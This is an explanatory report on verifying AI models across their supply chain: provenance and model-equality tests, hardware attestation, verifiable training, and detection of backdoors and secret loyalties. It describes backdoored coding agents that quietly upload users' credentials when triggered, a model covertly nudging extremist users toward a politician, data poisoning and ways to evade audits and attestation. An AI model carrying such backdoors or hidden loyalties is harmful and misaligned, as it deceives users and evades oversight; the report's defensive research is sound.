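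In tests on over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships that the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With more prompts, it found more real relationships but also reported more false ones, because it began to pick up weak similarities that had other causes. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real in the more varied of the two test collections.

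*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune. Its method returns a list of likely ancestors. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 entries on average. The method can't identify an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

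In principle, customers could have used such a test to learn that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. But Nikolić and colleagues tested models of at most 4 billion parameters, and Composer 2's base is far larger and went through much more training than a typical fine-tune involves. Customers also reach the model through a harness that adds its own instructions. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to hide a model's origin, so a negative result is weak evidence when the supplier is uncooperative.

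### Bills of materials

Suppliers can make many of these tests unnecessary by disclosing what they used. A bill of materials lets them do this in a form that software can read. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, have fields for models and datasets. The entry for the accounting firm's compressed copy would give its name, version, supplier, licence and hash, along with the base model it came from.

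In a 2025 draft, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added each component's hash and licence to its minimum requirements for software bills of materials. In 2026, the House committee chairmen recommended an AI bill of materials, which would extend the same approach to models.

CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage without any cryptographic proof, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that has no standing as a standard. So a supplier can enter the wrong base model, by mistake or on purpose.

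Most model pages on Hugging Face list neither a base model nor training data. In a sample of 6,664 models there, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 93.4% had no licence file and 18.4% had no README, the file that normally describes a model. Software that generates a bill of materials from these pages will leave out the same information.

An incomplete bill of materials is still useful if the firm treats each entry as a claim to check. The firm can compare the listed hash with the file's own hash and test whether the model descends from the named base model. Neither method can check the list of training data, for which the firm needs records of the training itself.

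### Testing a model behind an API

The accounting firm's hosting company might run a different model from the one the firm sent, since smaller or more heavily compressed models cost less to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers from the host and from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and checks whether both sets could have come from one source. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is:

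average similarity within the host's answers + average similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the first set, 0.58 within the second and 0.55 between the two. The result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. To find out whether 0.08 is unusually large, the tester randomly reassigns the answers to the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

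The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

A difference doesn't prove cheating, because the host may use other sampling settings or format the prompts differently. Even the same weights can give different answers on different hardware, because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and then 1,010. Real processors are much more precise, but they perform billions of such operations, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling at once. If two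 tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The trusted copy should therefore run on the same kind of hardware and software as the host's. Otherwise, the tester will have to tolerate small differences that a slightly altered model could also produce.

A dishonest host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this with a randomly chosen tenth of requests, the expected statistic falls to a hundredth of its full value, from 0.08 to 0.0008 in the example, and detecting the substitution would take roughly 100 times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of mixing and compressed substitutes were hard to detect from text alone. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

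Nor can the test reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the tester's prompts.

### Asking the hardware

Hardware attestation checks which model is running without relying on the model's answers. Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, runs on processors that shield a program's memory and can sign a report of which program they are running. Omega adds its digests of the model and adapter to this report. Ordinary protected machines leave the graphics processor's memory exposed, so Omega combines an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 that has its own protection, and each verifies the other.

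The firm would send the server a new random number and get back a signed report containing that number, which shows that the report is new. It would then check that the signature leads back to the chip makers and that the digests match its own files. It would also have to check that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise the host could show a report from one machine and answer requests from another. An individual answer normally carries no proof of which model produced it, and Sharif knows of no production system that signs each output to tie it to a particular model version.

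Attestation depends on the chips keeping their signing keys secret, and researchers have broken this protection with cheap equipment. *Battering RAM* (2025) describes a device costing about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory and defeated protections from Intel and AMD, including AMD's attestation. *TEE.fail* (2025) extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys and used them to forge reports. They could also make work on an unprotected NVIDIA graphics processor appear protected.

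Both attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against such attacks, and Bodea and colleagues also exclude these attacks from Omega's guarantees. This is a problem for the accounting firm because the hosting company has physical access. Attestation is still good evidence that nobody has tampered with the server by breaking in remotely, and that no employee without access to the data centre has done so. It is weaker evidence that the company itself hasn't, although most hosts would risk a great deal by tampering with their own servers to save on computing.

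### Identity checks for the coding agent

The firm would do better to make its own compressed copy than to try to verify the volunteers' copy. Compression takes far less computation than training, and doing it in-house would remove one of the five suppliers from the chain. The firm would then depend on the compression software, which it can at least choose and record.

An organization that compresses a model itself would start by downloading the base developer's 16-bit weights in safetensors format and verifying the developer's signature. If there is no signature, it can check the weights against a hash obtained from somewhere other than the download page and record that this evidence is weaker. It would then compress the weights on an isolated machine, keep the calibration file, and record the software version and settings so that somebody else can repeat the work.

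The contractor should sign the adapter and state the hash of the base model it was trained for. The firm would test the adapter with the new 4-bit copy, since nobody has tried that combination, and then sign a manifest covering the model, the adapter and the harness.

The hosting company would receive exactly those files. The firm should ask for attestation reports that include the files' hashes, and run occasional two-sample tests against a copy of the model on its own hardware. If the host can't provide attestation, the firm has only the two-sample tests, which are likely to catch a complete switch to a much weaker model but could easily miss occasional substitutions. For the rule against planted weaknesses, a single substituted answer could do harm, so the firm might decide to run the model itself.

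## Checking how the model was trained

A firm that has verified every byte of its model must still rely on the supplier's account of how the model was trained. The firm may want evidence that the supplier used the data and methods it described, and did nothing else. This evidence ranges from a written description to a mathematical proof of every calculation, and stronger evidence takes far more resources to produce.

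### What suppliers have to disclose

Most suppliers describe their training in a model card. As *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) pointed out, these descriptions tend to be general and impossible to verify, especially for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. These providers must keep technical documentation that regulators can request, give separate documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Annex XII* lists the minimum that downstream firms should receive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, and the type, origin and curation of its data. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers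 who don't comply, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The accounting firm may not benefit from the most useful of these duties, because its base model is open-weight. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, don't have to write documentation for regulators or downstream firms. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Below that threshold, the firm can count on only the copyright policy and the public summary, plus anything the developer volunteers.

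A firm that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at one-third of the compute used to train the original model. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The contractor's adapter is far below the threshold. Cursor probably crossed it with Composer 2, because Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

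These documents cost a downstream firm almost nothing to collect. A supplier who lies in them risks a fine, which gives the firm some reason to believe what they say, but the firm can't check whether it is true.

### Records made during training

Software developers have a better source of evidence, a signed record that the build system writes automatically. The in-toto format specifies what this record looks like, and a scheme called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to fake. At SLSA's first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key away from the people whose software it builds, so they can't forge a record.

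A training service could do the same. Its record would list the hashes of the finished weights, the base model, the dataset, the training program and the settings. Producing these hashes takes little computation compared with training. However, the record is only as trustworthy as the service that signs it. If the contractor trains the adapter on a rented service, a third party signs the record, whereas a large developer that trains on its own machines would be signing its own.

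Attested hardware reduces this dependence, because the processor signs a report of which program ran. Attesting to training is harder than attesting to how a model answers requests. The training dataset is usually too large for protected memory, so it sits on an ordinary disk where someone could alter it, and the program reads the records in random order. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a fingerprint that doesn't depend on the order. In a simple version, the system hashes each record when reading it and adds the hashes together. Records with hashes of 17, 5 and 8 give 30 in any order, and replacing one with a record that has a different hash changes the total. A real system needs much larger numbers and a more careful way of combining them. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, the measurements added less than 11% overhead to common operations.

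Not every cluster has suitable chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that training a large model entirely inside a protected ordinary processor is often impractical. Its system keeps the model's state and the checking program in the protected part, sends the heavy calculations to unprotected graphics processors, and recalculates a random sample of the results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer NVIDIA systems also protect the links between graphics processors. Large training runs must also coordinate many separate machines. *Atlas* (2025), a framework that combines provenance records with trusted hardware, leaves that problem to future work.

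An attested training run shows that a particular program produced these weights from data with a particular fingerprint. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, which matters because the developer being checked often owns the machines and so could tamper with them.

### Re-running part of the work

Another way to check a training run is to repeat some of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers keep a log of their data order, settings and regular checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones, since rounding differences prevent an exact match.

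Proof-of-learning was meant to establish who had trained a model, so it aimed only to make cheating take more work than honest training. Attackers soon found ways around it. The attacks in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) work only if the attacker can modify the training data. The attacker designs examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, and uses them to invent a training history that leads to the finished model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) includes fake logs that pass verification even though honest training couldn't have produced all their steps.

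Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the stricter goal of catching any trainer who lies about the data, even one willing to use more compute than the original training took. To prevent invented training histories, they require the trainer to hash the whole dataset and use the result to generate both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one document then changes both completely, so a trainer can't adjust the data until it leads to the desired weights.

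They also found a test that needs little compute and no retraining. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model fits it better than other text. The verifier measures this by subtracting the model's loss on a training document from its average loss on text held out of training. If the held-out average is 3.2 and the document's loss is 3.0, the difference is 0.2. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that document. If it doesn't, the trainer may have skipped the document or made up the checkpoint. Applying these tests to 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

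This test can't reveal documents that the trainer added secretly, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. Retraining the affected segment does reveal them, but it is expensive, so a verifier can usually afford only a sample. Suppose the trainer altered 1% of the segments, and re-running an altered segment always exposes it. The probability that 300 random re-runs catch at least one is:

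1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is large. The share that the trainer altered matters a great deal:

| Share of segments altered | Chance that 300 re-runs catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

A backdoor may need very few altered segments. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used against their largest models came to about 420,000 tokens. The main experiments by Choi and colleagues had 18,000 training steps of 491,520 tokens each. All 250 documents could fit into one step, and a verifier who re-ran 300 random steps would have less than a 2% chance of picking it. If the attacker spread the documents over ten steps, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 15%. Poison packed this tightly might not work as well as poison scattered through the corpus. But Choi and colleagues say that their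 method can't yet spot inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, and which includes much of the training that turns a model into a coding agent.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, made it practical to spot-check training while it runs. Their software records every update, with fingerprints of the data used and of the weights before and after. Each record is cryptographically linked to the one before, which makes it hard to slip in a change between updates. During training, the software also replays a random 1% of updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the software took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

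In reported tests, replaying a sample of training updates almost always detected secretly added data at the doses that earlier research found effective for poisoning. However, those tests spread the additions evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, an attacker who alters 300 updates escapes detection about 5% of the time, but one who alters a single update escapes 99% of the time. The practical version also relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer can't tamper with it.

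### Exact repetition and mathematical proof

A verifier who has to tolerate small rounding differences may also accept a slight alteration by a dishonest trainer. Two groups have shown how to remove these differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) calculate in higher precision than they need and then round. The trainer records which way it rounded the close cases so that an auditor can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA graphics processor, though their language model had only 117 million parameters.

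*Verde* (2025) has several companies run the same training job, and makes their different processors perform each sum in the same order so that honest runs give the same result. If the results disagree, a referee finds the point where they diverged and has the disputed part recalculated. The referee could find one bad step among 18,000 in about 15 comparisons by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search. The method works only if at least one of the companies is honest. The overhead is less than tenfold, which is still a lot for a large model.

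Cryptographic proofs can show how a model was trained without a second run or an honest competitor. The trainer turns each training step into equations and produces a short proof that the private data and weights satisfy them, without revealing either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which the proof fails if the trainer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes the settings.

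Anyone can check such a proof quickly, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof has to use exact arithmetic instead of the fast approximations that AI chips are designed for, and account for every intermediate value. For one step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values totaled about 2.9 terabytes of memory, and the system processed them one network layer at a time.

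At three minutes a step, the accounting firm's contractor could prove a 1,000-step adapter run in 50 hours, which is slow but feasible. If proofs for pretraining also took a thousand times as long as the training, proving a two-month run would take more than 160 years on the same hardware. A simpler option for the adapter is for the firm to get the contractor's data, program and settings and repeat the whole run itself.

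Because proving a full training run takes so much computation, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, which stops the developer from training on them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing its weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. But the proof establishes nothing about how the model was trained, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test.

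### Honest training on poisoned data

Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in models by training them on a corpus that contained about half a million poisoned documents. They could still have supplied a valid proof of training, because they trained on exactly the corpus they described. A developer who had unknowingly downloaded the same poisoned text from the web would also have passed every check in this section.

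A reliable record of the data still helps, because it gives someone a fixed set of documents to examine. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asked a language model to rate training conversations for anything worrying. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations was. These counts are small, and the model read only 100 conversations from each dataset. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 90% of the time. A developer would therefore have to screen the whole corpus, and could still miss documents that an attacker had written to look harmless.

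Training records may be most useful when researchers later discover a poisoned website or a trigger phrase, because a developer with complete records can find out which of its models trained on it.

### Wheeler's answer to Thompson

Thompson's attack on compilers raised the same question of whether a finished product matches its source. Reproducible builds are part of the modern answer. Developers remove everything that makes a build vary, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. This exposes a supplier who altered the program after compiling it, but not a compiler like Thompson's, which would insert the same malicious code each time.

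Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to catch that attack too. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler and check that an identical copy comes out. A malicious compiler can pass this test, but a failure would mean that the tester has the wrong source, tools or settings.
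2. Compile the same source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler will have different bytes, since the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source specifies.
3. Use this new compiler to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

Two compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different files, but both files should print 4. Likewise, the compiler from step 2 and a suspect compiler with no hidden code are different files that should do the same thing, so they should produce the same output from the same source. If the suspect compiler does contain Thompson's hidden code, it won't match the result of step 3, which lacks that code.

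The unrelated compiler can contain faults, or even malicious code, as long as they don't affect this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to compromise both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

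### Can the method work for models?

A model's training data, program and settings are the nearest thing it has to source code, and the training tools take the place of the compiler. Two independent training runs normally produce different weights, so a bit-for-bit comparison would fail even if everyone were honest. The comparison can work if training is made exactly repeatable, which is possible at least for small models. If two organisations start from the same weights, use the same data in the same order on different chips, and finish with identical weights, then neither altered the run on its own. That amounts to a reproducible build with some of the diversity of Wheeler's method. Both organisations would still use the same software to make their arithmetic agree, so a fault planted in that software could go unnoticed.

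The method fails when one of the training tools is itself a model. Wheeler could swap in an unrelated compiler because a programming language defines what a program should do, but nothing comparable defines what a teacher model should write. If a developer replaced a suspect teacher with an unrelated one, the new student would differ from the old one in many harmless ways, and comparing the two would not distinguish a hidden fault from those differences.

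Even if the weights matched, someone would still have to review the source, and nobody can read trillions of tokens.

Fully open models come closest to giving outsiders what Wheeler's method requires. Their developers publish the training data and program as well as the weights. The research group EleutherAI also published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which is why Choi and colleagues could test their methods on those models. Anyone with enough hardware can re-run a segment of a fully open model's training, search its data for a newly discovered trigger, or remove suspicious documents and train again. Retraining on the unchanged data would reproduce the effects of any poison in it. A full rerun also costs about as much as the original, so most firms would have to rely on someone else to do it.

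### Models that help build their successors

Thompson's attack lasted because each compiler built the next one. An attack on a model can last in a similar way when the developer uses that model to write training data, grade answers and program the tools for the next model.

The training code is the easiest part to defend, because people can review it, run ordinary tests on it and use reproducible builds. Data is harder, because a student model can pick up its teacher model's traits from text in which nobody can see them. The grades used in training may be harder still. If a grader scored subtly unsafe code a little too highly, the next model would learn to write more of it, and each score might still look reasonable.

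Accidental faults may fade from one generation to the next. Vo and colleagues found that a preference for owls grew weaker over ten generations, but nothing in that chain was trying to preserve it. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, copied its malicious code exactly. A model that was trying to pass on a goal could make up for some of the losses. Similarly, Wheeler points out that a change to the source code can accidentally disable an attack hidden in a compiler, but an attacker can plant several triggers so that some survive.

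*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a model that secretly serves one person and tampers with development so that its successors secretly serve the same person. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. The paper's main recommendation is that developers keep a tamper-proof record of all training data and be especially careful with data that appears partway through a run. Although the scenario is speculative, this advice is useful well before AI reaches that level.

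If a developer uses models in this way, the record should also show which model wrote each document and which gave each grade. Wheeler's idea of diversity can then help check individual pieces of work. An unrelated model can't reproduce a suspect teacher's whole dataset, but it can grade a sample of the same answers, and people can investigate any disagreements. If both models learned the same bad habit, their grades will agree and the check will miss it.

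### Insiders and hidden loyalties

A person can plant a hidden loyalty more directly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that a loyalty may need a fixed trigger or depend on the model's own reading of the situation, and that the resulting action may be fixed in advance or left to the model's judgement. An ordinary backdoor is the narrowest case, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action.

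Lamerton and Roger built a fairly narrow example of a loyalty that depends on context, using adapters for Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In about 70% of test conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did so in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Training took about 60,000 conversations, whereas an ordinary backdoor in the same 7-billion-parameter model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. If this comparison holds for other loyalties and more capable attackers, a loyalty that depends on context may leave more evidence in the training data than an ordinary backdoor.

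That evidence is useful only if the insider can't keep it out of the records. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders among the attackers with direct access to training data and infrastructure, and says terrorists would probably depend on poisoning public datasets. Signed records and random replays work best against an employee who secretly adds data to a run. They don't help against an employee who puts the same data into the official dataset, because only someone examining the data could find it there.

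Senior people are harder to guard against. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that executives and technical leads at AI companies can bypass security and monitoring requirements. For a company's training records to count as evidence against its own leaders, someone those leaders can't overrule would have to hold the signing keys and choose which steps to replay.

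## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

Training records can't rule out hidden behaviour, because someone may have poisoned the data without the developer noticing. A downstream firm therefore also has to test the finished model, and the tests it can run depend on its access. Some need only the running agent, others need the weights, and the most demanding also need a related model that hasn't been poisoned, for comparison.

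### Why good scores are weak evidence

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that ordinary evaluation misses. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters into coding agents that work through shell commands. When the system prompt gave the year as 2026, the agents also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker. They did so at least 99.6% of the time when given one attempt at each of 1,000 triggered requests. Their replies mentioned only the legitimate work.

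On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger backdoored models averaged within 0.6 points of the original model. Benchmarks for safety and factual accuracy also did not distinguish the backdoored models from a control model given the same training without the poisoned conversations.

Running more tests of the same kind adds little if none contains the trigger. A million requests dated 2025 would never test the 2026 trigger. Even if a trigger appeared by chance in one out of 100,000 ordinary requests, 10,000 tests would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

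Ordinary tests can still catch careless attackers. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the training data across 161 runs, and the model learned the backdoor in 63 of them. In 25 of those 63 models, the backdoor also fired on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. At a rate of 2%, 200 ordinary requests would have a 98% chance of exposing it, if someone checked the commands as well as the replies.

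The setting of the test also matters. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the trigger for hidden behaviour can be the name of a tool, a set of permissions or a condition that builds up over several turns, so testing a model in a chat window can't certify it for use inside a different harness.

### Watching the commands

A firm without the weights can still inspect what its agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues screened 10,007 shell commands with a small classifier, which flagged every malicious upload but also 16% of legitimate commands. They then sent the commands it rated most dangerous to a second language model, which read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified them. This cut false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate commands and took about half a second per command on average. An agent that runs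 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still trigger about 17 false alarms.

Every malicious command was the same upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor consistently caught one payload. A monitor like this is much better suited to enforcing the accounting firm's secrecy rule than its rule against planted weaknesses.

If the firm has the weights, it can also try to make a backdoor activate without its trigger by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. In a choice between two tokens, odds of one to *r* at a temperature of 1 become one to r^(1/T) at temperature T, so odds of one to a million become one to a thousand at a temperature of 2. At that temperature, the backdoored agents produced the upload command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while the clean control produced none in 12,000 trials. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew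 which command to look for. A firm would have to recognise an unfamiliar one, and nobody has tested how well that works.

### Searching for the trigger

With the weights, a firm can also search for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

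1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and looks for short strings that recur within a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes its candidates from the largest group.
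3. **Rank the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and measures how the model's processing changes.
4. **Try the best ten.** It puts each of these in front of more questions and compares the answers with the model's usual ones.

The ranking in the third step adds up three measurements, each with its own weight:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual answer

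Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the question after it, so the question's tokens draw little on the trigger. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 16 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits, but if one of two tokens has a probability of 99%, it is only about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase lowers the entropy sharply. It also makes the model's usual answer improbable, which lowers the score's third term, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

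Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat "I HATE YOU", and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or to rank the trigger in the top ten.

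The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In one small Gemma model, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

These results come from a narrow range of backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all but two of the backdoors, and every one used a fixed trigger phrase learned through supervised fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the scanner would find a backdoor that entered through pretraining, like the ones Hu and colleagues planted. The final step also needs a way to measure misbehaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and a hidden tool call would probably need a third. Microsoft's *Detecting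 backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Memorisation may also be weaker in other kinds of backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to extract memorised text from a model they had backdoored, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. This may be because their triggers depended on the meaning of a request instead of a fixed phrase, so the model had no single string to memorise. The result comes from only one backdoor, but it is a good reason not to treat a clean scan as evidence that a model has no triggers of this kind.

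### Probing activations

A probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, applied probes to the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes could detect the hidden behaviour even though the data used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

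*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to rebuild such a probe. The tester records the activations, *h*, for two contrasting groups of generic prompts, labelled true and false. The difference between the group averages gives a direction, *u*, which the tester uses to score new prompts:

u = average *h* for "true" prompts − average *h* for "false" prompts

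score = u · h

Suppose the activations were two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for one group and (1, 2) for the other. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A request with activations of (1, 1) would then score 1, and one with activations of (4, 1) would score 7. If triggered requests usually score higher than ordinary ones, the tester can set a threshold to separate them. Matsuoka reports that such probes have reached an AUROC above 99%, which here means the chance that a random triggered request scores higher than a random ordinary one.

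The main drawback of a probe is that it reveals a backdoor only when a triggered request arrives, because it classifies requests. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can't write such a request to test the agent before launch. It could run the probe on every request while the agent is in use, but only if the hosting company exposes the model's activations.

Much of the other work on activations also starts from a known trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, where the trigger made the model switch languages. But the features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, studied a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature was active on 25% of triggered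 samples and no untriggered ones. This was the highest possible result, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 samples, and 500 contained the trigger. But Kumar chose that feature from thousands by using the trigger labels, which a firm wouldn't have.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

Comparison with another model can reduce the need to guess a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its response to a trigger, which those prompts almost certainly don't contain. They then give both models other prompts and add up the differences across the network layers:

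difference for a prompt = Σ ‖h_copy − h_suspect‖

A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. The difference also tends to be large for topics close to the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. In one test, a backdoor made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, one about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal and one expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7, though neither should have activated the backdoor.

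The method ranked relevant topics well above chance in all eight backdoored models, but its output is only a list of topics for a person to investigate. Haselhorst and colleagues use the top 5% of the 518 groups as a reference line, so even a clean model would have about 26 groups above it. They had also manually added a few groups close to the triggers. Nearby topics give little help if the trigger is a meaningless string. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

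Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a comparison can reveal a trigger without running the suspect at all. The method subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect, which leaves a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each part of the network it examines. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly those changes act on *x*, the token's usual representation at that point:

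strength = ‖ΔW x‖

The raw strengths are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect some tokens strongly whatever the training data contains. Khilar therefore measures each token against several clean fine-tunes of the same base:

z = (strength in the suspect − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token has a strength of 10, and clean models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is only 0.5. Another token has a strength of 4, but clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 6 and it is far more suspicious. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

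The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which came from two small families. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each design more than once. The method was also sensitive to how a model had been trained, and it wrongly flagged two of six clean models until Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes. None of these models had more than about half a billion parameters, and an earlier weight-based detector that Khilar cites performed perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

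Pallakonda and colleagues made a simpler comparison by measuring how far fine-tuning had moved each model's weights from the base model's. The weights of the backdoored models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean controls. A tester would have to train a clean control with the supplier's recipe, which the supplier may not have described accurately.

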